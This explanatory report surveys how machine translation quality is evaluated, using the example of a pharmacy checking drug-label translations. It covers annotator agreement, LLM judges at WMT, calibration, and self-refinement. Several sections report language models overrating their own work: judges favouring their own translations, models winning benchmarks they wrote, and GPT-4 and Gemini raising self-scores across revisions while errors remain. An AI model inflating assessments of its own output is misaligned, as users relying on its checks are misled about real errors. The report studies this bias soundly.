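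To measure how far two annotators agree on where errors are, researchers treat one annotator's marks as the answer key and calculate the F1 of the other's marks, often character by character. This measure is strict, because two annotators can find the same mistake and still score low. In the earlier tablet example, if one marks "al mes" and the other marks all of "dos veces al mes", their F1 is only 0.55.

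F1 and alpha can give opposite impressions of how well annotators agree. In WMT's 2025 data for English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the second annotator's marks had an F1 of 93% against the first's, but Almaghout and colleagues found remarkably low alphas for the scores. Annotators often marked whole segments as wrong because the translations were so bad. Such marks inevitably overlap, but alpha doesn't count that kind of agreement.

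### Ranking systems and scoring single segments

At WMT in 2026, the best language models outperformed older automatic metrics at ranking translation systems and scoring single segments. In 2025, they led only at ranking systems. The table's 2026 results come from the organisers' findings, as reproduced by the Hunyuan team, and its 2025 results come from Lavie and colleagues.

| Year | Evaluator | Ranking systems | Single segments |
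|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| 2026 | chrF (letter sequences shared with a reference) | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| 2026 | COMETKiwi22 (trained quality estimation) | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| 2025 | Claude 4 (LLM judge) | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| 2025 | chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| 2025 | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

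To score the rankings, the organisers check, for every pair of translation systems, whether the evaluator's scores and the human scores agree on which is better, with similar statistical confidence. Guessing scores about 0.5. By this standard, language models are good at identifying which system a company should buy.

The segment scores for the two years are not comparable because the organisers changed the measure. The 2025 measure was how often an evaluator and an annotator agreed on which of two translations of the same segment was better, or that the two were equally good. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotator about 49% of the time, as did a control program that never saw the source text and so could not have known whether the translation matched it. Lavie and colleagues suggest that longer, harder texts and a wider range of languages may have contributed to that year's odd results. The measure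 may also have penalised language models for giving round scores, which produce many ties.

The 2026 measure is a correlation between score differences. If annotators put one translation 20 points above another, a good evaluator should show a similar gap. The annotation method and the languages had also changed, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from better models. One entry that used the older Llama 3.3 scored 0.510 on segments, well below chrF, so a language model is not automatically the better evaluator.

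Even a correlation of 0.736 accounts for only about half of the variation in the annotators' judgements, and some of the rest comes from the annotators' own inconsistency. Knowing which of two translations is better is also not enough for a pharmacist, because both could give the wrong dose.

An evaluator's rankings are less trustworthy when developers have trained a translation system to score well on that evaluator. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results without the systems whose developers might have done this, and agreement between the annotators and COMET22, a popular trained metric, rose from 0.71 to 0.77. Language models used as evaluators may similarly favour their own translations.

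### Spotting the worst translations

Lavie and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to the pharmacist's question. They counted a translation as catastrophic if an annotator had given it less than 10 points out of 100, and measured how well the other evaluators picked out those translations. Each automatic evaluator got the score threshold that suited it best, which flatters it slightly. These are the F1 figures for translation from English:

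| Into | Second annotator | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Control that never sees the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 73% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 39% | 61% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 49% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 19% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 15% | 16% | 13% |

The control in the last column judges each translation from its source text alone, and it shows that some of the other figures mean little. Claude 4 has an F1 of 77% for Egyptian Arabic, but if 61% of the translations are catastrophic, an evaluator that flags every translation would have an F1 of 76%.

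In Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, many of the catastrophic translations were in the wrong language, dialect or script, which the second annotator recognised much more reliably than the models did. Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the Arabic translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The human annotators gave these zero, as instructed, and their alpha was above 0.90. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores for being accurate, so their alphas were negative. This was a serious failure to follow instructions, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since most literate Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic. A simple program could detect Serbian in the wrong alphabet.

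In Icelandic, Estonian and Russian, where the catastrophes were more often ordinary translation failures, the models did about as well as the second annotator, but neither did very well. For Russian, the second annotator did no better than the control. When very bad translations are rare, two professionals may hardly agree on which ones they are.

### Finding the words that are wrong

When marking where errors were in the 2025 competition, the second annotator had an average F1 of 47% against the first, and the best automatic system had 13%. The gap is partly due to Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian, where annotators often marked entire segments. Over the other ten language pairs with two annotators, the human average falls to 27% and the best system's to 11%. For translations into Chinese and Japanese, the second annotator scored only 12%, close to the best systems' 9% and 10%.

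The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. GemSpanEval, which had the best overall average, marked little text. According to the annotators, 28% of what it marked was wrong, but it found only 11% of the text they had marked. Another system, AIP, found 20%, but only 10% of what it marked was wrong according to the annotators. With either system, someone who corrected only the marked words would leave in most of the errors the annotators found. These systems date from 2025, and newer models may locate errors better, since they score segments better.

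Almaghout and colleagues used a more lenient measure that counts two marks as a match if they share a single character. On the 2025 data, this gave an F1 of 0.45 between two people and about 0.31 between a model and a person, so differences over where an error begins and ends explain only part of the gap. At least 80% of the character positions the models gave did not match the words they had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words instead.

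### Can a model replace one of the annotators?

Almaghout and colleagues, who work at Apple, compared four models with human annotators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They used three sets of texts:

- long passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, which Apple had annotated twice under MQM
- WMT texts from 2023 in two language pairs, with three rounds of MQM annotation
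- WMT texts from 2025 in 14 language pairs, with two rounds of ESA annotation

They replaced each round of human annotation in turn with a model's and recalculated alpha. If a model is as good as a typical annotator, the replacement shouldn't lower agreement.

Including a model among the annotators usually lowered their agreement. The 2025 data contained 44 combinations of a language pair and a type of text, such as news or fiction. Gemini, the best of the four models, lowered agreement significantly in 20 of them, raised it in 8 and made no clear difference in 16. The other three models lowered it in 23 to 32. People did not agree well with one another either. Nearly all the agreement scores (alphas), with or without a model, were below 0.667, and the researchers conclude that both people and models are unreliable annotators in most settings.

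A model can also look good more easily when human annotators agree little with each other. In translation between two languages other than English, three of the four models agreed with the annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other, mainly because agreement between annotators was so low. For English into Hindi and Thai, the alpha between annotators was around zero or negative, and Gemini agreed with one round of annotation far better than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues take this as a sign that something was wrong with one of the rounds. A model can help find such problems, but when human agreement is this low, exceeding it doesn't show that the model judges translations well.

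Consistency can mislead in a similar way. When the Hunyuan team ran its own LLM judge ten times on each translation, the scores had a standard deviation of only 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so the team also checked how often each evaluator agreed with a group of experts on which of two translations was better. The judge agreed 60% of the time and the annotators 55% on average, compared with about 50% for random choice. The experts had started from the annotators' own scores, which may have favoured the annotators. Still, when translations were of similar quality, neither the judge nor the annotators could reliably pick the better one.

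The annotations from 2023 show which errors cause the most trouble. In this table, the figures for models are the range across the four:

| Type of error | F1 between two people | F1 between a model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01–0.13 |
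| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models came closest to the human annotators on major errors and mistranslations, which matter most for safety. On the web pages, most of them agreed with the annotators about the number of major errors at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. They did much worse on omissions, which could make a patient miss a whole instruction, and they never matched the annotators on untranslated text, such as the English *once* on a Spanish label. Some of those zero scores may come from labelling, because a model that marks the right word but calls it a mistranslation gets no credit for untranslated text.

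The models were not the newest, and three of them ran with little or no reasoning. The reported results also come from a single style of prompt, although adding worked examples to it had not improved the models' agreement with people. The results for models are therefore probably lower than the best achievable today, but better models would not increase the agreement between people.

### Taste and missed errors

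Low agreement could reflect taste, since two translators can reasonably differ over whether a sentence is awkward. If taste were the main cause, annotators would disagree about minor errors but agree about major ones, which affect the meaning.

Two people agree only slightly more about major errors than about minor ones. The F1 between them was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones in the 2023 data, and 0.32 and 0.23 in the 2025 data. For omissions it was only 0.36, even though a sentence is either missing or it isn't. Some of these disagreements are about how to classify an error that both people noticed. But even when any overlapping mark counted, whatever its category or severity, the F1 was only 0.51 and 0.45 in the two datasets.

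The F1 between two annotators can give a rough estimate of the share of errors a single reviewer finds. Suppose every marked error is real and each annotator independently finds a share r of the real errors. Each will then have marked a share r of the errors the other marked, so the F1 between them equals r. An F1 of 0.45 would then mean that each finds 45% of the major errors and that the two together find about 70% (1 − 0.55²). The true share for one annotator is lower than 45% if some errors are easy for everyone, and higher if the annotators noticed the same errors but graded them differently, or marked some that weren't real.

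*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that annotators miss errors. Thirteen professional translators, selected through tests and interviews, re-examined English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition without time pressure. A second group of in-house evaluators, who had strong English but did not need a translation background, used the same ESA scheme as WMT.

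| Annotators | Median time per segment | All errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The professionals marked about eight times as many major errors as WMT's annotators. The annotation scheme can't explain most of this gap, because the in-house group used WMT's scheme and marked nearly as many. Some of the additional errors may be debatable, since strict annotators mark more errors than lenient ones and the study covers only one language pair. But major errors are supposed to affect meaning or usability, so taste is a poor explanation for an eightfold difference.

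WMT's hurried annotations still produced a similar ranking. When Popov and colleagues ranked the eight sets of translations by overall score, all three groups' scores put the same three systems at the bottom, in the same order. The professionals' scores separated the better systems more clearly. A company could have used WMT's scores to avoid the worst systems, but someone who relied on WMT's marked errors to correct a text would have left in most of the major errors the professionals found.

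When taste matters in a text, even late-2026 models judge translations differently from people and from each other. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of memes from Russian-language films, Claude Haiku 5.5 penalised the wrong level of formality almost as heavily as the human evaluator did, but seldom penalised a lost rhyme. For one film, the judge models gave their best score to the set of translations that the human scored worst. These differences would matter much more to a subtitler than to a pharmacist.

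### Errors in the gold standard

Researchers measure evaluators against a human answer, which they call the gold standard. In translation, it can be a reference translation or a set of marked errors, and both kinds contain mistakes.

WMT annotators score the human reference translations alongside the machine output, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses those scores to assess the quality of the references. In the 2022 and 2023 competitions, the reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs examined. In 2024, it ranked first in none of three. It came second of 15 in Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 in English to Spanish, while the two German references came sixth and ninth of 19. Over the three years, the share of reference segments with at least one marked error ranged from 19% to 87% across language pairs, with a median of 40.5%.

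Machine translation has not overtaken human translators in every language pair. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025, with harder texts and more languages, the human reference alone ranked first in five language pairs, though it placed around the middle for Russian, Chinese and Czech-to-German. The result also depends on the annotators. WMT's annotators ranked the 2024 Russian reference first among eight sets of translations by number and severity of errors, while the professionals in Popov and colleagues' study ranked it third.

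Kim and colleagues then tested how faulty references affect the metrics that rely on them. They damaged German, Chinese and Korean reference translations of English texts in seven ways, such as adding typos, reversing a negation or swapping one person's name for another's. Each metric scored the same translation against both the clean reference and the damaged one. A good metric should give the higher score with the clean reference.

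When the damage was a reversed negation, the metrics got this wrong in only 2% to 7% of segments. When it was swapped names, the two most robust metrics, MetricX and xCOMET, got it wrong in about a quarter of segments, and chrF in 98%. When Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems, the swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems. People who saw the clean and damaged references side by side, with the source text, preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases across all seven kinds of damage.

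The MetricX and xCOMET results are better evidence than the chrF result that a metric can miss a plausible wrong name. A wrong name in the reference should normally reduce the reference's overlap with a correct translation, but chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. A changed name alone is unlikely to cause that rise, so the damaged references probably also resembled the translations more closely in other ways.

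Evaluators that don't use a reference largely avoid this problem. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with excellent references to pairs with mediocre ones. With the mediocre references, chrF's agreement with the human ranking of systems was 0.15 lower, while the agreement of GPT-4.1, which saw no reference, was only 0.03 lower.

Every evaluator is scored against the other kind of gold standard, the annotators' marks. Suppose a checker finds all 1.74 major errors per segment that Popov and colleagues' professionals found, but the gold standard contains only the 0.22 that WMT's annotators marked. If those are all among the 1.74, the checker has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 13%, because every error missing from the gold standard counts as a false alarm. Its F1 is 0.22, although it has made no mistakes. The low scores of automatic systems at locating errors may therefore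 partly reflect gaps in the gold standard. A second annotator who works as quickly as the first will tend to miss the same errors, so these gaps lower their score less.

In 2026, WMT changed how it collects human scores and how it produces reference translations. Its annotators now see several translations of the same document at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method on English-to-Japanese translations from 12 models. It took less time and produced less noisy results than scoring each translation separately. Many of WMT's references are now post-edited or machine-made. Annotators scored one machine-made set, the subject of *In the Blind*, as if it came from another competitor.

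### Passing a text without review

For the first time, the 2026 competition also asked participants to identify segments that contain no errors and could be published without further human work (WMT, 2026), which is close to asking whether a particular text is safe. The organisers score the yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if all the answers match the annotators' and around 0 for guessing.

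To build an evaluator for this task, *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) counted a segment in its development data as error-free if it scored at least 85 out of 100 and had no marked errors. If two people had annotated the segment, their average score had to be at least 85, but only one of them had to have marked no errors, so a segment could count as error-free even if the other annotator had marked an error.

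A stricter definition would leave fewer segments to pass, because annotators often disagree about which ones are error-free. In Almaghout and colleagues' analysis of the 2025 data, the F1 for identifying error-free segments was 0.47 between two people and 0.05 to 0.37 between a model and a person. On the 2023 texts, it was 0.10 between two people and at most 0.15 between a model and a person. Almaghout and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the length of the segments. When a segment contains several paragraphs of nearly perfect translation, one annotator will usually find a small flaw that another accepts.

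The task is too strict for a pharmacy because a label fails for a harmless missing accent, and too lenient because the scoring penalizes passing a wrong dose no more than passing the missing accent. A pharmacy would need to know what share of the passed labels contain a major error, which a single correlation coefficient does not show.

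## Tests of models judging their own translations

In most of these tests, the evaluator scored translations that other systems had produced. A pharmacy with only one AI system is more likely to ask that system whether its own translation is right. This is self-assessment, which can mean three things.

A program can read a model's confidence in its translation from the model's token probabilities. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model computes these probabilities as it translates, so no further prompt is needed, but not every provider releases them.

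A user can also ask the model to rate its confidence, and it may output "90%". This figure is generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

Finally, the model can review its finished translation in a separate pass, either to score it, list its errors or rewrite it. A user who types "please check your translation" into a chatbot is asking for this.

### Why a correct word can have a low probability

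A model translating "Take with food" into Spanish might give "Tómelo" a probability of 40% as the first word, "Tómese" 35% and "Tome" 25%, though all three can begin a correct translation. The same model might then translate "Are you constipated?" and give the wrong word, "constipado", a probability of 97%. Someone who checked only the low-probability words would examine the correct translation and skip the wrong one.

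*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes a key difficulty in judging translations by token probability. The probability measures how likely the model is to produce one wording rather than another, and several wordings may be correct.

Researchers also use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the possible tokens:

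Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. For the three Spanish verbs it is 1.56 bits. For "constipado" it is only 0.19 bits if a single alternative has the other 3%, so entropy has the same weakness as probability.

A model's stated confidence could avoid the problem of competing wordings, because the model can rate "Tómelo" as correct even when other wordings would also work. It doesn't help catch the error "constipado", because the model treats that word as correct.

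### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the words it gives 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. To measure this, researchers put words with similar confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its words that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

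Calibration error = Σ (words in group / all words) × |share correct − average confidence|

In an invented example, a model gives 80 words a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them (95%) are correct, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives another 20 words a confidence of 50%, but 16 of them (80%) are correct, so the gap is 0.30. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the words gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06.

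Good calibration doesn't necessarily help find errors. If 5% of the words in a text are wrong and the model gives every word a confidence of 95%, its calibration error is zero, but its scores don't distinguish the wrong words from the correct ones. A pharmacy could use these confidence scores to estimate how many errors a batch of labels contains, but not to decide which labels to check. The F1 score for finding wrong words is more useful for that decision.

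### Five ways of asking a model how sure it is

Marashian and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence. They used English texts from WMT's 2024 competition, which Aya23 and Llama3-70B had translated into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors under ESA, and the researchers counted every token inside a marked error as wrong, whether the error was minor or major. They then showed each model its own translations and asked about them in five ways:

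- for a list of the parts it was not confident about
- for a number from 0 to 1 for each word
- for one of six labels for each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain"
- for a number for each token
- for one of the six labels for each token

To turn the numbers and labels into flags, they chose a cut-off for each method on 100 segments per language and tested it on the other 534. These are the averages over the five languages:

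| Method | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3 | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful parts | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number per word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label per word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
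| Label per token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Random flags | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |

Every method found wrong words better than chance, but none did it well. Asking the model to label each word was the best method for Llama3 but the worst for Aya23, so a user could not know in advance which method to use.

The scores are low partly because errors were rare. A program that flags tokens at random, at the rate real errors occur, has precision, recall and F1 equal to that rate. The last row therefore implies that only about 4% of Aya23's tokens and 6% of Llama3's were wrong. When errors are that rare, even a decent detector raises mostly false alarms. Some apparent false alarms may have been real errors that WMT's hurried annotators missed.

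Entropy had the lowest calibration error for both models. Confidence expressed as numbers had a higher calibration error than confidence expressed as labels. The numbers were also coarser than they looked, since all were multiples of 0.1 and nearly all of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2. Where Llama3's confidence did not match its accuracy, it was too low, so the model underrated correct words.

The calibration error also shows roughly how much of the text the models listed as doubtful. If a listed word counts as zero confidence and any other word as full confidence, an error of about 0.3 means the models listed nearly a third of the text. A pharmacist who saw a third of every label highlighted would soon stop looking at the highlights. When the researchers asked about each word separately, both models flagged too much punctuation and too few nouns and names, which on a drug label include the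 drug's name.

The model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its internal confidence, as reflected in its token probabilities. The correlation was never above 0.19 for any method, model or language, and it was sometimes slightly negative. If the two signals catch different errors, using both might find more than either does alone. But the correlation could also be low because both signals are mostly noise, which their low F1 scores make plausible.

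Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at finding their own errors. Marashian and colleagues asked their questions in a new session, without telling the models who had written the translations, to avoid biasing the answers. Their results may not apply to a user who asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation.

### Do models favour their own translations?

A model that ranks its own translation first may be biased, or its translation may be the best. Researchers can tell only by comparing its scores with those that other models or people give the same translation. If the model's scores are higher, it may still be scoring every system's translations too high. A good test also has the model score other systems' translations and checks whether the gap between its scores and the other judges' scores is larger for its own.

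In *MITRA-Swarm*, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 verses and passages of classical Sanskrit into English with models from Google's Gemma family. A Gemma judge scored drafts during the process, and an unrelated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scored the finished translations. The Gemma judge's scores were higher in all 12 versions of the system, by 1.9 to 6.8 points out of 100.

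Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-preference, but a Gemma model produced every translation, so a Gemma judge that gave high scores to translations from any model would have produced the same result. In some versions, the Gemma judge also chose which draft to use. The draft a judge scores highest is often one it has overrated, which would widen the gap even without self-preference.

*FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of bias because people judged the same translations as the models. Each judge saw two Chinese translations of an English or Russian sentence and chose the one that was more faithful, more fluent or closer in style. Some of the translations came from an earlier version of GPT-4o or from Qwen2. The researchers compared how often a later model in the same series preferred these translations with how often the other models and the human annotators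 did. Both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 favoured their own series more than the other judges did, on all three criteria and for both source languages. If quality alone explained this preference, the other judges should have chosen those translations just as often.

The models in that study were also inconsistent judges. For English to Chinese, swapping the order of the two translations changed about a third of the judgments, on average across seven models. The bias may differ in current models, since the two that Gao and colleagues tested for it date from 2024.

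A model may favour its own translations because it prefers familiar wording. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each paraphrase, in their own style, 100 Yoruba-to-English translations from a specialised translation system. They compared the models' scores with those from BLEURT, an automatic metric that uses a reference translation. Before paraphrasing, GPT-4 and Gemini scored the translations lower than BLEURT did. Afterwards, all three models scored more generously relative to BLEURT, mainly because the paraphrasing had made the translations worse and the models mistook the changes for improvements.

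Two 2026 studies found little or no self-preference. Burkert and colleagues used three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to score round-trip translations from 1 to 5, and compared each judge's score with the mean of the other two. On average, judges scored models from their own maker 0.025 points higher, and their own model 0.035 points higher. Nearly all of this came from the Google judge. The effect was far too small to change which models did well. The judges saw only English, but the tested model had written the back-translation, so familiar wording could still have influenced a judge from the same maker.

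The other study, *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), tested ten systems on translating film and television dialogue between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each translation against about 16 yes-or-no requirements, such as whether it used polite Korean. When Gemini judged its own translations, its scores were 0.3 points higher than Grok 4.3's, a difference that could easily be chance, and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that Gemini does not favour its own translations.

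Gemini was about as strict as the neutral judges with its own translations, but it scored two weaker systems 10 to 22 points lower than they did. That could be favouritism, or Gemini may notice failures that the other judges miss, which would lower the weaker systems' scores more because they have more failures. DeepSeek in particular tends to answer yes. When the researchers reversed the wording of the requirements, its accuracy fell by 58 points, compared with 6 for Gemini.

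A rough calculation suggests that the difference in strictness may not fully explain the results. In the main results, Gemini failed the weaker systems on about 23% of the requirements and itself on about 10%. If the neutral judges missed the same share of failures in Gemini's translations as in the weaker systems', gaps of 10 and 22 points between Gemini and the neutral judges on the weaker systems should shrink to about 4 and nearly 10 points on Gemini's own translations. The actual gap was at most 2.4 points, which is consistent with some favouritism.

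Another of their checks, however, suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not favour its own family, because it gave a smaller Gemini model less of a lead than the other judges did. The two weaker systems were that model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and Qwen3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek scored Flash Lite nearly 3 points above Qwen, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored it only 0.6 points above.

The question format may also have reduced self-preference. Judging whether a translation uses polite Korean depends less on taste than picking the better translation, so these results do not necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that self-preference depends on the model and the question, and that it can be small.

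A model can be biased toward its own translations and still not rank them first. *DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 systems on long specialist texts in Chinese and English, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge even though it was also one of the systems tested. Gemini gave GPT-5 76.7 points out of 100 and itself 71.3. The third-placed system got only 59.7, and the ranking alone cannot show how much of Gemini's lead over that system came from judging its own work.

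### When the model also writes the test

Test material is scarce for many languages, so developers sometimes have a model write the texts for a benchmark and then score the translations. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a set of texts in Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text scored the results. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is the best:

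| Translations by | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each of the three models came first on its own test. Only one can be the best translator, so at least two of the tests gave the wrong winner.

The researchers separated the effect of writing the test from the effect of scoring it. When they kept the models' texts but replaced the models' scores with those of an independent automatic metric, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others' texts. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the models also did the scoring. Scoring alone also produced a bias. With texts written by people, each model ranked its own English translations 0.30 to 0.44 places higher than the other two models ranked them.

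These figures probably overstate how biased each model is, because part of a model's measured bias may come from the other models' bias. If Claude ranks its own translations too high, it ranks Gemini's too low, and Gemini's ranking of itself then looks more inflated by comparison.

Models seem to have an advantage in translating their own texts because they write repetitively in languages they handle poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba repeated the same phrases many times, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own repetitive texts better than the other models did. When a model had to write a reference translation along with each text, it also tended to write texts that were easier for it to translate. Choosing the most varied texts reduced a model's advantage on tests it had written.

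For translation from English into Aymara and Bemba, the bias was at most 0.15 places and went in both directions. All three models write varied English, so their test texts had a less recognisable style. A pharmacy that translates English labels therefore has less reason to worry about this bias than a developer who tests translation from Bemba. The researchers did not measure the bias for widely spoken languages such as Spanish, where translations score so close to perfect that it would be hard to detect.

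The same concern applies to Haznitrama and Oh's study, because Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the requirements and judged the translations. If the requirements happened to suit Gemini's way of translating, the neutral judges, who used the same list, would have given it the same advantage, and comparing the judges could not reveal this.

### Asking a model to revise its own work

In self-refinement, a model translates a text, lists the errors in its translation and rewrites it, often several times. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. Each model translated 100 texts from each of Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, then revised its translations for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's own scores could not fall.

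The scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations kept rising, but the BLEURT scores did not. A graduate student also marked errors in 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, as measured by another automatic metric. To a reader who sees only the target text, they therefore look better even though their errors remain.

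One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and GPT-4 and the human rater each deducted 11 points. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "At this point" to "Presently", but the translation still described four animals developing diabetes. GPT-4 now found no errors, while the human rater again deducted 11 points.

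The researchers then used a program to give GPT-4 a list of the wrong words, with the type and severity of each error but not the correct words. After two revisions, GPT-4's translation had the mice's age and recovery right, and the human rater deducted only 1 point. GPT-4's Yoruba was evidently good enough to correct the mistake, but it had not found the mistake unaided. So a model may be able to correct an error that it missed in its own review, and a person who can only point to the faulty words may still help a lot. The program could find those words because it had a reference translation, which a pharmacy does not have for a new label.

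Self-assessment can also go wrong when a model writes several drafts and picks the one it rates highest. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, choose among its own Yoruba translations. It overrated its translation by 8.8 points when it wrote one draft and by 20.9 points when it chose from 32. Any judge that makes random mistakes would show some increase, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad draft that the judge happens to overrate.

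Larger models may be more resistant to this bias. Overrating levelled off after about five rounds of revision in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones. These models are all old now, so the study is better evidence of how self-refinement can fail than of how often it fails today.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested self-refinement on a 2026 model, Gemma 4. Self-refinement used nearly twice as many tokens as a single translation and raised the average score from 85.27 to 85.39 out of 100. This 0.12-point gain is smaller than the 0.21 points that the researchers attributed to random variation between runs.

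The full system also had a revision loop, which ran only if the Gemma judge scored a draft below 80 points. Of 999 items, 948 got the same final score with and without the loop. The loop improved 24 and made 27 worse. If the Gemma judge's scores were too high, many drafts that needed revision may have skipped the loop.

The system improved more when it had new information. Classical Sanskrit verse often leaves out subjects and objects, and one component searched the neighbouring passages for them. Removing that component lowered the average score by 0.44 points. That effect was still small, and nearly all versions scored close to 85, so GPT-4o mini may have been too weak a judge to detect improvements from self-refinement.

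Many current models can also reason before they answer, so they can check a draft before the user sees it. Burkert and colleagues found that switching reasoning on reliably improved round-trip translations, most of which were single sentences. Zhao, Wen and colleagues found the opposite with texts that averaged about 1,700 tokens. Qwen3-235B scored 50.0 with reasoning and 59.7 without it, while Claude 4 scored 53.5 with reasoning and 54.0 without it. With reasoning on, the models tended to summarise the source text or add their own material. Neither study shows how much of the reasoning went into checking.

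## Tests of comparing several models and of translating back

A second model may recognise that "constipado" is wrong when the model that wrote it does not, because the two have different gaps in their knowledge. Users can bring in other models in four ways:

- Several models translate the text separately, and a program measures how far each translation lies from the others.
- A different model reads the source text and the translation, then gives a score or lists errors.
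- Several models review the translation, and a program averages their scores or counts their votes.
- A model translates the text back into the source language, and a person or program compares the result with the original.

For the first method, a program converts each translation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program averages the embeddings of the other models' translations and calculates how far the remaining translation is from that average:

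Distance = 1 − cos(embedding of this translation, average embedding of the others)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. If two models write "once a day" and a third writes "three times a day", the third translation should be the farthest from the others. But a harmless difference in style also adds distance, and if all three models make the same mistake, the distance can't reveal it.

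The most direct evidence on these methods comes from two 2026 studies of translation from Pali, the ancient language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Few people can check a Pali translation, but much of the canon has been published in English, so researchers can check which of the methods' warnings were right.

### Distance from human translations

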